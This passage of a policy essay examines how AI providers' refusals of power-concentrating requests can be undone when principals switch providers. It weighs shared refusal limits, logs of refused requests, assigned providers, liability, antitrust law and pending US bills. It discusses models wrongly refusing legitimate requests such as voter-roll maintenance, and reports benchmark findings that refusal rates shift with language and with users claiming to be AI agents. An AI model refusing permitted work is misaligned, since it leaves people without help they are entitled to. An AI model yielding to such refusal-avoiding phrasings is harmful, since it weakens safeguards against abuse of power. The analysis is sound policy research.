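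The two papers can therefore both be right. Competition can improve safety when unsafe behaviour harms paying customers, and weaken it when those customers benefit from the behaviour or can't detect it.

The record so far does not show AI providers steadily loosening their restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on military use but gave up a contract to keep two. In Liu and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused more political requests than its older GPT-4o. Two models are too few to show a trend, but they are a reason to treat loosening as a risk that is not yet an established pattern.

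### What a refusal can do even if the principal goes elsewhere

A provider's refusal may prevent harm even if the principal can use another provider. Suppose that 100 principals ask the best model for a program to track their opponents, and that half of its programs would work. The model refuses, so 30 principals give up and 70 use a weaker model, whose programs work 40% of the time. The refusals cut the number of working programs from 50 to 28.

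These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many principals give up. Those who do are probably the least dangerous. If their programs would have failed anyway, refusal helps only because the substitute is worse, and that benefit will shrink as other models improve.

Delay can be enough to stop a plan that has a deadline. In January 2021 Trump had only days to get the Justice Department's letter to Georgia signed before Congress counted the votes. A surveillance system usually has no such deadline, but a delay of several months still gives courts, journalists or voters more time to intervene. The Pentagon's long switch away from Claude gave them less extra time, because Anthropic kept supplying Claude in the meantime.

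A refusal can also warn others, though professionals are better placed than AI providers to give that warning. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) discusses a proposal by Gadinis and Mangels that gatekeepers should report suspected wrongdoing to regulators, as banks do under rules against money laundering. A report would be useful even if the client then hired someone else. When an AI model refuses in a private conversation, the user may be the only person who knows. Reporting would also do little good if the principal were a government that controlled the regulator.

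A principal may sometimes follow advice to stop. Gilson quotes the American lawyer Elihu Root, who said that about half of a decent lawyer's practice was "telling would-be clients that they are damned fools and should stop". An AI model can give the same advice, and an official who had not thought about the legal risks might take it. The advice is unlikely to dissuade someone who already understands the plan and wants it to succeed.

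Despite these benefits, a refusal may send the principal to a provider with weaker safeguards, or to an open-weight model that no provider monitors. The provider that refused can then no longer see what the principal is doing or limit the damage. This is a serious argument for keeping some customers, but only if the provider can monitor how they use the model and intervene. Anthropic could not monitor or intervene once Claude was running on the Pentagon's systems.

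## Which safeguards could be carried over to AI providers?

When one provider refuses a request, the principal can try another. A safeguard therefore has to bind the other providers too, or hold the principal responsible for what it does with the help. The remedies tried in the professions suggest four approaches: setting common minimum limits, disclosing refused requests, assigning providers rather than letting principals choose them, and imposing liability.

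### Common minimum limits

Under a common minimum, every capable provider would refuse the same short list of requests and could refuse more. The rating agencies showed in 2010 that a refusal can last when every large firm takes part, although the agencies were protecting themselves.

Anthropic and OpenAI already publish limits that could go on such a list. In Martorell and colleagues' summary, Anthropic says its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and OpenAI says its models should not help erode civic participation.

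Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids Claude outright from helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society. In less extreme cases, Claude is supposed to weigh whether the user is gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or the press can still check that power, and whether the user is acting openly. The reason given is that past power grabs needed many soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse, and AI could make those people unnecessary. These limits also apply to requests from Anthropic. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, not its models for specialised uses.

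OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, mostly names forbidden uses, such as persecution, mass surveillance, large-scale manipulation and eroding participation in civic processes. OpenAI also says it does not want power concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals, but that is an aim for the company and doesn't specify how a model should handle a particular request.

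The two sets of rules overlap most on surveillance and persecution. A list of forbidden uses is easier to test and copy into a shared standard than Anthropic's questions about process and accountability. Those questions can cover methods nobody has listed, such as an official quietly taking over a legislature's powers, but two companies could apply them and reach different answers.

Providers have some common ground to build on, since all 24 models in PowerBench refused power grabs most often, requests to disempower others less often, and requests for self-empowerment least often.

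*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) proposes shared limits for developers and governments. Developers would ban help with coups in their models' rules and in their government contracts. Governments would accept that official AI systems must not serve partisan ends and that no one person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The paper also proposes that armed forces buy AI from several providers, so that no single company can build in a hidden loyalty. Buying from several providers makes it easier to switch models after a refusal, as does the Pentagon's decision to use several models.

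One provider outside the agreement can undo most of its effect. In the earlier example, five providers each refuse 90% of blatant requests, so a user who tries all five is blocked 59% of the time. A shared limit that raised each provider's refusal rate to 99% would raise that figure to 95%. If a sixth provider outside the agreement refused only 20%, a user who tried all six would be blocked 19% of the time.

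Models would not behave alike even if their providers signed the same text. Martorell and colleagues found that each model refuses much more in some languages than in others, and that the languages differ from model to model. The odds that a model refused to help with a power grab roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. Models also helped others take power from the United States more often than they helped US users take power from others. Someone would have to test compliance with the shared text in many languages and with many kinds of user, or principals would shop for phrasings that avoid a refusal.

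### Could a shared limit break antitrust law?

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and an agreement to turn away the same customers can count as an illegal boycott. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an unlawful agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Associated Press, 2026). Their complaint is about the pace of development, but a customer refused under a shared rule could bring a similar one.

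A good motive may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by saying that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this because competitors cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI companies would have a better case if they agreed only to refuse help with coups and persecution, and did not restrict price or output. Courts often weigh the benefits of an industry safety standard against its harm to competition, but no company can be sure of the result before it signs.

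Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for a narrow list of limits. Companies can also avoid an agreement altogether. Each can publish its own limits and decide separately whether to match a rival's, or they can lobby for a law. Courts generally protect such lobbying, even when competitors do it together, and a law would also bind companies that would never have signed an agreement.

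The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the three companies are already exploring a joint body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed it, wants it to test the most powerful systems before release and be funded mostly by the industry. But FINRA's power comes from the law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and the SEC oversees its rules. Without similar backing from Congress, an AI developer could stay out and take on the customers that members refuse.

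The head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, accused the large US developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and said the real dispute was over who writes the rules. Some economic research supports this worry. Kireyev and Vitorino concluded that uniform refusal policies could favour proprietary providers. In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety level leads a provider to invest more in safety, but a strict one cuts its profits and can drive it out of the market. The model covers routine errors, so it is little help in estimating what a company would lose by refusing to help with a coup. For most companies, that loss would be close to nothing. A small developer might spend much more on proving compliance than it would lose by refusing such requests.

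OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. If so, a rule that left only two providers in the market might block some disempowering requests but give those two companies a great deal of power. This is a good reason to keep the list short and to pay for small developers' testing with public funds.

### Exposing refused requests

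A refusal would matter more if someone other than the user knew about it. When a government department or large company used an AI model, a log could record each refused request, the office that made it and the reason given. An auditor or legislative committee could then ask whether the customer had obtained the same help elsewhere. Disclosure did not stop companies from shopping for audit opinions, but the SEC used the earlier refusals against the accountants in the North Carolina case.

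Most entries in such a log would be false alarms. If 100 of 100,000 requests from government offices are improper, a model that refuses 90% of those and mistakenly refuses 1% of the rest will log 90 improper requests and 999 proper ones. Only about one entry in twelve would be an improper request. An auditor would do better to look for offices that took the same refused request to several models.

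A principal who knows about the log can also avoid refusals by going straight to the most lenient provider. Logging fulfilled requests too would close this gap, but the log would then contain everything an agency asks.

Someone independent also has to read the log. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, the officials who audit federal agencies from within. A congressional committee is harder to dismiss, but its majority may not want to embarrass a president of its own party. On classified systems the customer would have to keep the log, because Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The customer might then be able to edit it.

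AI developers could hire outside auditors to check their own conduct. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given leading developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. But if each developer chooses and pays its own auditor, it can shop for a lenient one, as companies can in financial auditing.

AI providers could also warn one another when they refuse a customer's request. Accountants have a similar rule for clients that are companies, but it would be dangerous to apply it to individuals. Chinese models often refuse to help citizens with lawful politics, so a shared file of those refusals would list people the police might want to find. Even in a democracy, a historian whom one model had wrongly refused could come under suspicion from every other provider. Providers should therefore share records only about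 institutional customers, if at all, and should show those customers what they have shared.

Incident reporting could at best partly substitute for records of refusals. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common incident reporting protocols. But people usually report an incident when a system has done something wrong, and a model that correctly refuses to identify protest organisers has worked as intended. Lawmakers would have to require those records separately.

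### Letting an independent body choose the provider

For sensitive public uses, such as police databases or electoral rolls, a law could stop government agencies from choosing their own AI provider. An agency would describe its project to an independent body, which would pick a qualified provider and pay it from a central fund. If the model refused, the agency could appeal to the body but could not take the work to another company.

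In the earlier example of five models that decide independently, having to accept the first answer would raise the agency's failure rate from 1.2% to 41.3%.

Assigning auditors showed no clear benefit by itself in South Korea, while Gujarat's combination of assignment with re-checks and other reforms worked, so a scheme for AI would need re-checks as well as assignment. A second model or a human team could examine a random sample of the provider's work. This would catch both improper work and refusals of proper requests.

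Random assignment among very different models would also be arbitrary, because refusal rates differ so widely that two police forces making the same request could get opposite answers by chance. Providers would need common minimum limits before requests could be assigned this way.

Relying on one assigned provider conflicts with the argument for using several, which the Pentagon made after its dispute and Davidson and colleagues make for a different reason. But having several providers helps a principal shop for approval only if any one of them can approve the work. If two independent models each refused 41.3% of requests and both had to approve, the agency would fail to get approval 66% of the time. Requiring both would suit a few grave decisions, such as putting a citizen under surveillance, but would be intolerable for routine work because it would also increase mistaken refusals.

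The body is the weakest point. A government that wants to take power can appoint the body's members, as presidents choose who leads the Office of Legal Counsel. It can also exempt a project by declaring it urgent or secret.

### Liability for the provider or for the principal

A provider that had to pay the victims of a disempowering request would have a reason to refuse it even if a competitor would accept it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model bill that makes developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. People could sue up to six years after discovering the injury, which matters because a secret surveillance programme may stay hidden for a long time. The bill would also void contracts that force other companies to cover the developer's liability.

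One model bill exempts end users and the businesses that deploy a model, who are the principals here. A second, from the Future of Life Institute (2026), instead lets courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable and divide the damages according to each party's contribution to the harm. That fits refusal defection better, since the principal chose the purpose.

The Fulcrum describes a federal policy proposal that takes the opposite view, that developers should not be responsible when somebody else misuses their tools. There are good reasons for this view. A provider often sees only one harmless-looking part of a project, and broad liability could lead providers to train models to refuse anything political. Some studies found that rating agencies gave more false warnings after their liability increased. Liability may also send principals to small providers with little money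 to lose, just as companies shopping for going-concern opinions often moved to smaller audit firms.

Making the principal liable avoids some of these difficulties. The tax law of 2010 penalises a taxpayer whose transaction has no economic substance, whatever opinion the lawyers gave. Similarly, a company that used AI to track and blacklist union organisers would pay the same penalty whichever model had helped, so finding a willing model would give it no legal protection. A court could treat an earlier refusal as evidence that the company had been warned, though it should first ask whether the refusal was sensible.

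This works for companies and for officials who fear the next government, but it works badly against a government in office. US law protects the federal government and its officials from many lawsuits, and a Justice Department that the president controls is unlikely to prosecute a project the White House ordered. Provider liability is more useful in that case, because private victims can sue a company without the government's cooperation.

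### What the bills before Congress would do

In early December 2026 Congress had three major proposals on the most advanced AI models. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues describe the main differences:

| Proposal | Who would test models | Control over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |
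| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Advanced models need approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | The government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards |

All of this concerns what a model can do and whether its developer can control it. None of the proposals, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, requires models to refuse disempowering requests, keeps a record of refusals or stops a principal from trying another provider. Federal standards under the SAFE AI Act could perhaps include a common minimum, but the regulator would have to decide to write one.

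The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for "unintended actions" that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers while doing another task, the hospital could sue. This liability would probably not cover a surveillance program that a ministry ordered and received, because building it was an intended action. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's separate draft, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Whether it would help in such cases depends on how the final text treats harm that the user intended.

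An older Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, covers misuse more directly. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, a business that deploys an AI system could be liable for misusing it but could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent. A principal that qualified as a deployer might therefore avoid liability because its provider could pay.

The stronger proposals carry their own risk, because a regulator in the Commerce Department answers to the president, who may also be the principal whose request was refused. If every advanced model needs approval, officials could delay one that refuses too much and quickly approve one that complies. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk suggests this pressure could be real. Congress could reduce it by giving the regulator fixed terms and letting developers challenge its decisions in court.

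None of the three would override stronger state laws. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", so a state could add limits on disempowering requests or a duty to keep records. Federal help would also come slowly. Bills that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027 lapse and must be reintroduced, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it became law.

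### Who remains out of reach

Almost none of these measures would apply to open-weight models. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would hold a developer responsible for five years after releasing such a model, which might discourage some releases. But it would not remove the copies people already have, and a copy that a user has retrained keeps no log.

US law could reach foreign providers only in part. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the AI LEAD Act would require a foreign developer to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers before offering its system there. The attorney general could ask a court to stop a developer that did not. This would help an American victim sue, but it would not affect a foreign ministry that uses a foreign model at home. Foreign models are not necessarily more lenient than American ones, but a US minimum would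 not bind them.

A state that trains its own model has no provider to refuse it, so only its engineers, courts and voters could object. Strict rules for commercial providers might lead a government to build its own system sooner, and outsiders would then know less about what it was doing.

Effective safeguards would also make wrongful refusals harder to get around. Suppose an election office wants to remove dead voters from the roll, and a model mistakes this for a purge of opponents. If five models each wrongly refuse 1% of legitimate requests, and their mistakes are independent, the office will almost certainly get help from the next model it tries. If all five follow the same rule and make the same mistakes, 1% of legitimate requests will be refused by every model, perhaps days before an election. The problem would be far worse if the shared rule protected incumbents and the models refused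 to help citizens organise a petition.

Any shared limit therefore needs a fast appeal to a person, and it matters who that person works for. An appeal to the provider gives a private company a say in public decisions, which the Pentagon objected to when Anthropic offered to approve exceptions by telephone. An appeal to the government lets it judge its own request. A court is more independent but slower. After the Justice Department refused to approve the Bush administration's email surveillance in 2004, the administration took about four months to resume it under a judge's order.
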